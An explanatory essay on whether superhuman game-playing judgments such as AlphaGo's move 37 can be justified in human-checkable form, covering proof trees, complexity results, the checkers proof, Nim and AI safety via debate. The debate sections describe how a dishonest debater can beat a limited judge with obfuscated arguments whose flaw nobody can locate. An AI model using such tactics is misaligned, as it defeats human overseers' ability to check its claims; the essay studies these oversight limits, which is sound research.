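# Whether superhuman intuitive judgments admit short justifications that humans can check

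## What would it mean to justify an intuitive judgment in a form a person can check?

An *intuitive judgment* is a verdict that a trained network or an experienced person produces without explicit steps leading to it. An experienced chess player may feel that a position is lost before working out how, and a neural network may rate one move above another without producing anything a person would recognise as a reason. Such judgments can be reliable even when nobody can give the steps behind them. A *justification* is an argument, addressed to a checker, that a particular judgment is correct, whether or not the judgment was produced that way. Justifications matter most when the source of the judgment is better than everyone who might check it, because a person who cannot redo the work has to follow an argument or take the verdict on trust. The argument is useful only if the person can get to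 the end of it. Board games are the standard cases because their rules are exact and programs now outplay the best people.

### Move 37

The best-known case comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. On move 37 of the second game AlphaGo, playing Black, turned away from a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone next to a single white one in a different area. According to a Wired report quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016), the move might have made sense in another situation but was completely unexpected at that place and time.

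AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to hold it down. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, farther from the edge than players normally do. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating on the game, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. According to a poster in the online thread *what was so great about move 37*, Redmond assumed that the person entering the moves had misclicked, and the commentators then said that they did not understand the move and that it was known to be bad. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, says on Google Arts & Culture that the move goes against all conventional teaching.

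Google put the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could supply such a figure because its training had begun with human games. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* describes how DeepMind fed it 30 million moves by skilled players until it predicted the next move 57 percent of the time. The figure therefore predicts what people would play and doesn't measure how good the move is. A blunder that no professional would make could get a figure just as low, and Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game.

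People gave different kinds of reasons for move 37 afterwards. Lee said it changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he now thought was creative. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, gave a player's reasons: the shoulder hit made some odd earlier moves work, and AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory there. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page calls the move pivotal and says it helped win the game. But Yoo Changhyuk, another top-ranked professional, thought Lee lost because of mistakes he made in overtime, according to the match log, Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). If Yoo is right, the result of the game is weak evidence for the move. Better evidence came three years later from KataGo, a newer Go program. In KataGo's analysis, shown in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), Black makes one other exchange first and then plays the same shoulder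 hit.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, has a simpler design and plays chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its two components, a neural network and a search.

The policy and value network takes in a position *s* and produces two outputs, written (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*). The first, **p**, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, *v*, is a number that estimates the result of the game from that position, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

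The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each point in a line, it favours moves that few earlier simulations have tried, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to good values so far. When a line reaches a position the search has not explored before, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for each move that led there. Finally, AlphaZero chooses its move based on how often the simulations went through each candidate.

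AlphaZero starts from random play and learns by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce a quantity whose main terms are (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**. The squared term pulls the network's estimate of the result, *v*, towards the actual result, *z*. The other term pulls the network's move probabilities, **p**, towards **π**, the distribution over moves that the search produced. As a result, the network learns to propose moves without searching that once took a long search to find.

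AlphaZero's search resembles calculation, and its network resembles intuition. A patient person could print out every line the search covered and replay them. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, scored a position in 2016 by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight, so a person could see which feature had made the difference. AlphaZero's *v* has no such list behind it. DeepMind could not have written one for Go either. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found heuristics that worked for Go, and the knowledge had to come from learning.

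Printing the search would not by itself justify a move, because most of its lines stop before the end of the game, at positions the network has evaluated. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from chess in which most players would capture with the rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The printed calculation runs for eight moves and ends with the words "White is better". A reader can check that every move is legal and that the replies look sensible, but the calculation includes no steps that support the final verdict. AlphaZero also seems to be at its best when it relies on such verdicts. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, quoted in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), says that it excels in positions with no concrete solution to calculate.

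### Proof, case, account and lesson

People who doubt AlphaGo's move 37 tend to ask for an explanation, but they might mean any of four things: a proof that the move wins, an argument that it is probably better than the alternatives, a true account of why AlphaGo chose it, or a lesson that would let a person find such moves.

A proof that move 37 wins would have to include a winning reply for Black to every move White could make, at every turn until the game is decided. This set of continuations, called the proof tree, is far too large to write out for a position like this one. The proof may not even exist, because White might win with perfect play from that position. In that case no black move wins by force, and the most anyone can say for move 37 is that it gives Black better chances than the other moves.

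Kierulf's remark about the earlier stones and KataGo's agreement both count as justifications of that weaker claim, since both bear on whether the move was right. A strong player can test Kierulf's reasons on the board, at least in part. KataGo's agreement is probably the stronger evidence, but nobody can test it that way. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo in July 2026 only with a two-stone handicap, and International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying that an even game is currently impossible to win. A person who accepts move 37 because KataGo agrees with it is therefore trusting one program instead of another.

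A true account of what caused a choice does not by itself justify the choice. AlphaGo played move 37 because of how its search and networks weighed the candidates, and the networks weighed them that way because of their training. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, katbailey argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value from games against itself, and that chance could easily have kept it from ever exploring moves of that sort. All this may be correct, but it doesn't show whether the move is good. The same kind of account would fit AlphaGo's move 79 in the fourth game, which commentators called a mistake. The account can become part of a justification if someone adds that the process that produced the move is usually right, but the justification then rests on the *track record* (the measured past accuracy of the source).

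An argument can also justify a judgment without describing how it arose. In a procedure called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran experiments on debate with people in place of the AI systems. They found that even an honest debater may have to give an argument unlike the reasoning that led to the answer, because that reasoning used shortcuts the judge has no grounds to accept. This is harmless if the judge only wants to know whether the answer is correct. It matters to someone who wants to know what a system is doing, and for that purpose a persuasive account can be worse than none. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim describes a widely used family of methods that mark which parts of an input mattered to a network's decision. When she and her colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights,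 so that its predictions became random, the methods produced explanations virtually indistinguishable from the original ones.

A justification can also teach a lesson that applies to other positions. Kim says that people can perhaps understand move 37 in retrospect, "in pages of details", but do not know how to generalise it, so they have a case for the move but no lesson. Professionals have also copied moves with neither. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reports that players had taken up an early corner invasion that some versions of AlphaGo favoured, but without clearly consistent wins, perhaps because they did not know how to follow it up. A lesson does not justify any single move, since a good rule of thumb can fail in a particular position. But it can make a person better at checking moves, which is one reason Schut and her colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's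 concepts to four grandmasters.

### Certificates, and what "short" is measured against

Some claims are easy to check even when the answer was hard to find. For example, solving a Sudoku may take an hour, but anyone given the completed grid can easily confirm that the puzzle has a solution. They check that the grid matches the printed digits and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. The check is the same whether the solver used logic, guesswork or a neural network. The completed grid is a *certificate*, a piece of information that lets a limited checker confirm an answer quickly.

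Checking the opposite claim, that the puzzle has no solution, requires an argument that rules out every way of filling in the squares, because no single completed grid can prove it. "This move wins" is closer to that kind of claim. It covers every reply the opponent might make, so one good continuation isn't enough to prove it.

Sometimes a claim can be justified without its most obvious certificate. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* uses the example of RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. The factors would be a certificate, since anyone could multiply them. Without them, one can run a primality test and supply a proof that the test is always right when it reports that a number is not prime. This argument is sound and not especially long, but checking it requires some number theory.

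A justification is *human-checkable* if a competent person can verify every step in the time available without trusting the source. Both this definition and the word "short" depend on several things, most obviously time. Lee spent more than 12 minutes of his two hours of main thinking time on his reply to move 37 (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). A contributor to *what was so great about move 37* offered $50 for a written explanation, or up to $100 for an excellent one. The contributor was willing to study it for up to eight hours, and hoped that an ordinary reader could get something useful from it in 30 minutes. An explanation that takes eight hours to study is no use to a player during a game. DeepMind's comparison of search per decision gives a rough measure of the gap between human and machine search, with a human grandmaster looking at hundreds of moves and AlphaZero at tens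 of thousands.

The checker's training also matters. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify step by step. Part of this gap comes from skill, and much of it from vocabulary. A Go player needs only the words "shoulder hit" to understand a shape and its usual purpose. Kim's example is *jeong*, a Korean word for an attachment somewhere between liking and love that grows slowly and is never romantic. She can give a rough idea of it in a few sentences, but to convey it properly she would have to explain a good deal of Korean culture. She expects the difficulty to be greater between people and machines, because they share less.

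So an argument can be short in one vocabulary and impractically long in another, and teaching the checker a new concept can shorten it. But Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert may trust a concept from long experience rather than because anyone has derived it from simpler principles. Kierulf's sentence about the shoulder hit is brief, but agreeing that the earlier stones now "work" is itself an intuitive judgment. A strong player can make that judgment independently, but a beginner has to take someone else's word for it and so can't check the argument, however short it is.

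### Two ways of knowing

These difficulties stem from a distinction between two broad ways of knowing something, which Barnes and Christiano adopt as a working hypothesis. One is step-by-step reasoning about what follows from what, as in logic or computation. The other is learning from many examples and generalising to a new case.

Knowledge reached step by step comes with its own justification, because a checker can follow the same steps. The support for a generalisation is spread over all the examples it was learned from. For instance, AlphaZero's estimate for a position rests on the games it played against itself in training, and the reason to believe the estimate is that relevantly similar positions tended to turn out well. A checker could in principle look through those games, but could not easily inspect what makes the positions relevantly similar, because the network's measure of similarity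 is what it learned in training.

Intuitive knowledge may still have a step-by-step argument in its favour. Barnes and Christiano find it plausible that much of what a trained model knows has such an argument, and that a person could understand each step, though the whole might be enormous. Chess and Go are finite games, so a complete argument exists for every correct verdict about who wins with best play, even if the player reached it by feel. But that argument may not fit on a page.

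## How long is a proof that a chess or Go move is right?

The proof tree for a winning chess move contains one move for the winner at each turn and every legal reply by the opponent, and each line ends in checkmate. If a move mates in 3, the opponent gets two replies. With 30 legal replies each time, the tree has 30² = 900 lines, which a person could check in two and a half hours at ten seconds per line. A mate in 10 gives the opponent nine replies, so the tree has 30⁹ lines, or about 2 × 10¹³. Reading them at one line per second would take more than 600,000 years.

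The proof is still much smaller than the search for it. Someone who doesn't yet know how to mate in 3 may have to try 30 moves at each of five turns, which makes 30⁵ lines, or about 24 million. The proof needs only 900 lines because it leaves out the winner's other options. The same saving applies to a whole game, but the proof is still too long for people to check. The Chessprogramming wiki gives an estimate of 10¹²³ for the full tree of chess, based on 35 choices per turn and 80 turns. Prescribing a single move for one player at each of their 40 turns leaves about 10⁶² lines. Many of these lines pass through the same positions, and a proof needs to deal with each position only once, but the wiki's estimate for the number of different positions is 10⁴⁶.

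A proof is much shorter when the loser has few legal replies. If each of the winner's moves leaves only two, the tree for a mate in 10 falls from 2 × 10¹³ lines to 2⁹ = 512. Sacrifices that give check often limit replies this way. In one well-known pattern, Black's king is in the corner on h8 behind its own pawns on g7 and h7, and White has a knight on h6. White moves the queen to g8, next to the king. The king can't take the queen because the knight protects it, so Black has to capture with a rook, which then fills the king's only free square. White's knight mates on f7. The proof tree has one line, and a beginner can check it even though the first move gives away a queen.

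A quiet positional move, such as AlphaZero's retreat of its queen to regroup its pieces, leaves the opponent free to play almost anything, and the game may last another 40 moves. If the position is a draw with best play, proving that the move is right requires two trees of moves, neither of which ends in a quick mate. One shows that the move holds the draw, and the other shows that the opponent can stop every alternative from winning.

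### What complexity theory proves

Some cleverer kind of proof might be much shorter than the tree. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, partly answers whether one exists. Ordinary chess comes in only one size, so theorists consider chess on an *n* × *n* board, with correspondingly more pieces, and ask how hard it is to tell whether White can force a win.

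In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and a complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. In 1983 James Storer proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of moves is limited to a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*². PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* that a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time if the limit stays the same as the board grows, as it does for "mate in 3".

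For Go, Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that the game on an *n* × *n* board is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. J. M. Robson later proved it EXPTIME-complete, but only under some versions of the ko rule, which stops players from capturing single stones back and forth forever. His proof works under the Japanese rule, which forbids only moves that restore the position before the opponent's last move. It does not work under most Chinese and American rulesets, which forbid a return to any earlier position. John Tromp, who works on the mathematics of Go, wrote in the thread *Paper “Complexity of Go” by Robson* (2018) that the Chinese case was an open problem.

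A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. If every winning position in *n* × *n* chess had such a certificate, chess would be in NP. Since chess is at least as hard as everything in EXPTIME, NP and EXPTIME would then be the same class. For Storer's version, NP and PSPACE would be the same. Most theorists believe that both equalities are false, which would mean that some winning positions have no short certificate, but nobody has proved that either is false.

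Two related puzzles help show why a proof can be long. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) mentions Solo Chess, an NP-complete puzzle for one player. Every move is a capture, so a solution can't have more moves than there are pieces, and anyone can check it by playing it through. In a helpmate, the two sides cooperate to checkmate one of them, so a solution is also a single line of moves. But Brunner and colleagues proved that helpmates are PSPACE-complete, and the line can be exponentially long. Proving a forced win in unrestricted chess can require many lines, because the proof must cover the opponent's possible replies, and there is no useful limit on how long each line can be.

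These complexity results describe growth as *n* increases, but ordinary chess and Go have fixed boards, so the results don't establish how long the proofs are in the real games. Lichtenstein and Sipser note that 19 × 19 Go is finite, so a table could in principle hold a winning strategy. Even a polynomial certificate might be far too long for a person to check, and an exponential one might be manageable on a small enough board.

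The results also concern the hardest positions, which may look nothing like the ones people play. In the helpmates that Brunner and colleagues constructed, long rows of bishops act as wires, surrounded by walls of jammed pawns and bishops. The EXPTIME-completeness theorem is compatible with almost every position from real games having a short proof, and also with almost none having one. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?* takes EXPTIME-completeness as "prima facie evidence" that chess has a large core of tactics that will always resist simple analysis. That may be true, but the theorem supports it only weakly.

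The theorems are about forced wins and don't directly apply to claims about probability. Someone who claims that a move scores 55 percent among strong players can support that by having strong players finish the game from that position 1,000 times, which would give a margin of error of about three percentage points. This evidence is short, but it depends on who played the games, and better players might find a refutation.

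### The proof that checkers is a draw

Checkers (8 × 8 draughts) has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Researchers at the University of Alberta worked on it from 1989, and Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. It was the most complex popular game solved at that time.

In the checkers proof, one program worked up from positions with one piece and computed the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Other programs searched forward from the opening position until their lines of play reached this database. Checkers players must capture whenever they can, which clears the board quickly and limits the possible replies.

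In one part of the proof, Black opens by moving a piece from square 9 to square 13. If White answers 22–17, Black has only one legal move, and the search proved that the resulting position is a draw, so White can be sure of at least a draw. The search also proved that Black gets at least a draw against each of White's six other answers. The opening 9–13 is therefore a draw. To get the value of the whole game, the researchers then had to prove that none of Black's other first moves wins.

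After removing everything the proof did not need, Schaeffer and colleagues had a tree of about 3.3 million positions. A person reading one position per second without a break would need 38 days to get through it, and would have read only the top of the proof. From the end of a stored line, a search of about two minutes has to continue the play into the endgame database, because saving every line in full would have taken many tens of terabytes. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore defend the result in other ways. They verified their computations, other people independently checked parts of them, and a comparison of the main lines with human analysis found no errors in the computer's results. They also argue that a mistake 40 moves from the start, counting both players' moves, would be very unlikely to change the final result. These are good reasons to trust the computation, but a person who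 relies on them hasn't followed the proof.

Grandmasters correctly believed for decades that checkers was a draw, but no one has yet found a proof that a person could read. A proof for chess is much further off, because the number of positions in checkers is only about the square root of the number in chess.

A short proof can sometimes show who wins without showing how. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides, and one of them always succeeds. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then put a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win, which contradicts the assumption. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy. Anyone can check this argument in a few minutes, and it works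 for a board of any size. But it doesn't identify a winning move, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody knows the strategy for large boards.

### How one idea can replace a tree

Fraenkel has also argued against the common view that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. His counterexample is Nim, which can have more moves than chess and still have a very easy winning strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from any one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins.

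Suppose the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 objects. To find the right move, a player writes each number in binary, then puts a 0 under each column that contains an even number of 1s and a 1 under each column that contains an odd number.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is 010 in binary, which is 2. The winning move makes the sum 0. Taking 2 objects from the heap of 3 does this, because it leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, whose sizes in binary have an even number of 1s in each column.

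This wins because any move from a sum of 0 makes the sum nonzero, and the next player can always return it to 0. A move from 0 changes at least one binary digit of a single heap, so at least one column becomes odd. To return the sum to 0, the next player finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap with a 1 in that column, and flips that heap's digits in all the odd columns. The leftmost flipped digit goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. A player who keeps leaving a sum of 0 therefore always has a reply, and since the heaps keep shrinking, that player eventually takes the last object.

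Without this idea, the proof tree for taking 2 from the heap of 3 has 196 lines. The difference grows quickly in larger games. With two heaps of 20, the player who moves second wins by copying the opponent's last move in the other heap. The full tree for that strategy has more than 2 billion lines, while the argument for copying takes one sentence. The shorter proof is just as certain, because the concept has its own proof, which a person can check once and then use in every game of Nim.

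A few chess concepts work in a similar way. When a pawn is advancing to promote and only the enemy king can stop it, players imagine a square whose side is the pawn's path to the last rank. In the simplest cases, the king can catch the pawn if it can step inside the square, so nobody has to list the king's possible routes. Most chess concepts have exceptions, though. Knowing that White's king is safer can help a player find a good move, but it can't replace a branch of a proof unless someone shows that no exception applies.

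Go players shorten their analysis by dividing the board. Near the end of a game, the position usually breaks up into several local fights, which Müller and Gasser analyse with the mathematical theory of games. If ten separate fights could each be in ten different states, the whole board could be in 10¹⁰ states, but analysing the fights separately would involve only 100. The theory then combines the local results. Players still have to decide when to gain points in one area and when to keep the initiative so they can move elsewhere first, and Müller and Gasser write that this can be too hard even for professionals. Wolfe, in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, proved that on boards of any size the combined problem can be hard even when every local fight has a small game tree. So dividing the board greatly shortens the analysis in many positions, but it doesn't guarantee a short proof.

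### Turning endgame databases into rules

Chess endgames with few pieces are a good place to look for shorter proofs because computers have already found the right answers. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played king and queen against king and rook from a table of four million positions. According to *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985), Thompson built the table by working backwards because he had no complete set of rules for playing the endgame. The table gives a correct move for every position, but it doesn't give a person any general reason for the moves.

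Donald Michie, an early British AI researcher, wanted programs to produce knowledge that people could also use. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* explains his idea of a "human window" through a trade-off between time and memory. A player could search afresh at every move, which takes a lot of time, or look up the answer in a huge table, which takes a lot of memory. People can't search or memorize much, so they need something in between that is small enough to remember and quick enough to apply.

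Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report two attempts to find out how well people could understand difficult endgames. In the first, the endgame expert A. J. Roycroft studied two bishops against a knight, in a project supported by Thompson's complete database. Later tests showed that he had achieved only "partial mastery". The second attempt used two bishops against a queen, an endgame with about 100 million positions. The researchers sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to publish their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie suggest that the complexity of the problem had awed the grandmasters, but they may have had other reasons for not replying.

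The same project had trouble checking the database itself. Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of only one way to do it, which was to build a second database from scratch and compare the two, so they set out to do that. Even with a complete list of correct answers, they therefore relied on a second computation to check it.

Dividing a win into stages can greatly shorten its proof. Suppose a player can force mate in 33 moves, and the defender has three replies to every move except the last. The full tree has 3³² lines, nearly 2 × 10¹⁵. If the player can split the win into 11 stages of three moves, the first ten have 3³ = 27 lines each and the last has 3² = 9, for a total of 279. But this works only if a single argument for each stage covers every position in which that stage can begin, so the player needs a concept that picks out what those positions have in common.

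Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, proposed a way to find such stages automatically. Their method divides an endgame into stages with different objectives and learns to score positions separately for each stage. A program then uses those scores to search a few moves ahead. They wanted the program to reach its goals reliably, as a human expert would, even if it might not win as fast as possible. Accepting slower wins makes sense here because a slower plan may need far fewer exceptions.

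Matej Guid and Martin Možina later joined them to work on king, bishop and knight against a lone king, an endgame that takes up to 33 moves to win and that grandmasters have occasionally failed to win. A chess expert explained positions that the learned rules handled badly, and the program used those explanations to improve the rules. The result was an ordered list of goals, from restricting the enemy king to delivering mate. Chess teachers who reviewed the instructions considered them suitable for lessons, but their approval doesn't show how often a student who learns the list would win. The list also doesn't prove that a given position is won, because someone would still have to check that each goal can be reached.

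Other endgames look less promising. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* gives best play from a position that takes 243 moves to win. In 1976, Tigran Petrosian, a former world champion, and Viktor Korchnoi drew a game after reaching a position that was winning for White, according to a partial database of endgames with eight pieces. The chess website Lichess describes the win as tricky even with a chess program's help.

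## Can a debate replace a proof that is too long to read?

A proof that a Go move wins has to answer every reply the opponent could make. The record of a single game covers only one reply at each turn, so anyone who knows the rules can follow it to the end. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) argued that if both sides play well enough, a single game is evidence about the whole tree of possible games, and proposed training AI systems to debate other questions in the same way.

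In the proposed debate, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most useful true information. One side can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI safety via debate" gives the everyday example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. Neither of them lists every fact about beaches and weather. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was good enough to beat Alaska, her original answer. The debate stays short because it follows a single path through the tree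 of possible arguments.

### What an ideal debate can decide

Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. The judge can test one number at a time but can't go through about 10³⁰ of them. Alice therefore has to say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range, and the judge gets the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the two smaller counts is false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. If Alice's total was right and she keeps telling the truth, Bob never has a false count to point to.

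Irving and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Let *H* be a test that the judge can carry out in polynomial time. A judge who works alone on a question *q* can decide only the problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If Alice supplies a certificate *x*, the question becomes whether some *x* passes the test *H*(*q*, *x*), which covers NP. If Bob may reply with *y*, Alice wins only if

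∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that there is an *x* that works against every *y*. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. The proof takes two lines, because complexity theorists already knew how to write any PSPACE problem as an alternating formula of this sort. Chess on an *n* × *n* board with a polynomial limit on the number of moves is in PSPACE, so an ideal debate could settle it even if some winning positions have no short certificate.

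### When the debate is the game

A debate about a Go position amounts to playing the game out. One copy of AlphaZero proposes a move, another copy answers it, and they continue until the game ends. The judge only has to check that the moves are legal and count the score, which a novice can do. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also describe a Go match this way, with each move as an argument that the player's strategy is better.

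Suppose two copies of AlphaGo had finished the game from move 37 and Black had won. A novice could confirm the win, but if White made a mistake after move 37, the win wouldn't prove that the move was winning. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but find it hard to say which moves were mistakes. So the judge can check the result without trusting anyone, but has to trust that the losing side found the best replies. The game therefore gives the same kind of evidence as 1,000 games between strong players from that position, but only one sample of it.

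Strong players can also produce the wrong verdict. When Petrosian and Korchnoi drew from a position that was winning for White, a judge going by the result would have called the position a draw. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming optimal play, but nobody can play chess or Go optimally.

Some games are also too long to play out. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but Tromp and a colleague have constructed artificial games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves. Irving and colleagues therefore want debaters to be able to admit that a question is too hard, provided they can defend the admission. In a debate limited to 100 moves, Alice can claim that the game will take longer and then try to avoid losing within the limit. Bob refutes her if he wins by then. Otherwise, the judge knows not to expect an answer from a debate of that length.

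Kovařík and Carey use a simple model to study how long a debate must be. The answer to a question depends on certain features of the world, and in each round each debater truthfully reveals one feature. The judge then works out the expected answer from the revealed features. If there are at least as many rounds as relevant features, the true answer wins, because either debater alone could reveal all of them.

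A debate can fail if it has too few rounds. Suppose the judge must decide whether an odd number of ten switches are on, and each switch is independently equally likely to be on or off. An honest debater who reveals one switch per round can show the judge all ten in ten rounds. In nine rounds, if the opponent brings up only irrelevant facts, the judge learns the state of nine switches and must still put the chance of "odd" at 50 percent. If a verdict on a chess position depended on many features in this way, the debate would have to be correspondingly long.

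### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They recruited judges online and accepted those who correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The judges could therefore follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

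Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement early and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. If the debater and the teammate gave different meanings, the judge could see the inconsistency.

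They found no such remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it with reasonable effort. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number whose factors nobody has found. One debater, Honest, correctly says that it has smaller prime factors, and the other, Dishonest, says that it has none.

Honest relies on the result of a primality test and defends the test by claiming that a certain lemma is true and that, if it is, the test is always correct when it identifies a number as not prime.

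Dishonest also gives an argument in two steps. He picks a number *X* that a factor seems about as likely to lie below as above, and claims that no prime factor lies below *X* and none lies above it. Honest knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If she could always tell, she could keep halving the range, and after at most 2,048 correct choices she would have a factor. The same halving method worked in the debate about counting primes because the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so Bob could always name the half with the false count.

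Dishonest now makes the same complaint about Honest's proof, saying that one of her steps must be wrong but he doesn't know which. Any step of Honest's proof that the judge checks will be correct. If the judge follows Dishonest's argument down to a narrow range of numbers, the claim that the range contains no factor is almost certainly correct too. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who says it contains a mistake somewhere.

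Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work on a real judge. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in her proof is some evidence that it is correct. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable difference in the physics debates, which included problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments there were also long and could fail because of one bad step. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater.

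An obfuscated argument is also easy to make. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks any statement *A* that seems about 50 percent likely to be true, then asserts "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if it isn't. The debater can split each assertion again the same way, using a new statement, which gives four claims with one falsehood among them. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2 percent chance of finding the false one. Questioning the debater can't reveal it, because the debater doesn't know where it is either.

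### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only polynomial amounts of computation, a judge can trust them only on claims in the class MA, a version of NP in which the checker can use randomness. MA is named for Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and sends a single proof of polynomial length, and Arthur, who checks it in polynomial time with the help of random coin flips. A problem is in MA if, whenever the answer is "yes", some proof leads Arthur to accept with probability at least 2/3, and whenever the answer is "no", every proof leads him to accept with probability at most 1/3.

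In practice, a debater has to be able to write down the whole argument in terms the judge understands. Proponents had hoped to use debate to verify an exponentially large argument while the debaters unpacked only a small part of it. If the debaters have to be able to write it all out, they may as well give it to an AI checker trained to imitate a person, which can read every step. This can still cover arguments far longer than anyone could read, but the arguments have to be small compared with the computation used to train the system.

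A judge can check some long arguments by sampling their steps, because the conclusion doesn't depend on every step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 at random. If one bad step is enough to make the conclusion false, the judge has a 2 percent chance of catching it. If the conclusion is false only when at least 100 steps are bad, the judge has at least an 88 percent chance of catching one of them. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is either small enough to check in full or robust enough to check by sampling.

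Learned intuition is a large part of the reason, and it also explains the gap they see between what experts can be confident of and what those experts can justify to a layperson. An argument for a layperson can't use the expert's concepts, so it has a different structure, and the expert's experience may not help them find a flaw in it.

An expert may still find an obfuscated argument suspicious. In the comments on their post, Barnes imagines a debater who has solved many physics problems and feels that a particular approach to another one will get messy. A judge without that experience can't check the feeling. She thinks debate probably works badly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data, and mentions "learning the prior" as an attempt to fill the gap. AlphaZero's evaluations are this kind of knowledge. In chess, the players can at least play on until the result is clear, whereas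 a debate about physics may stop at a claim the judge can't settle.

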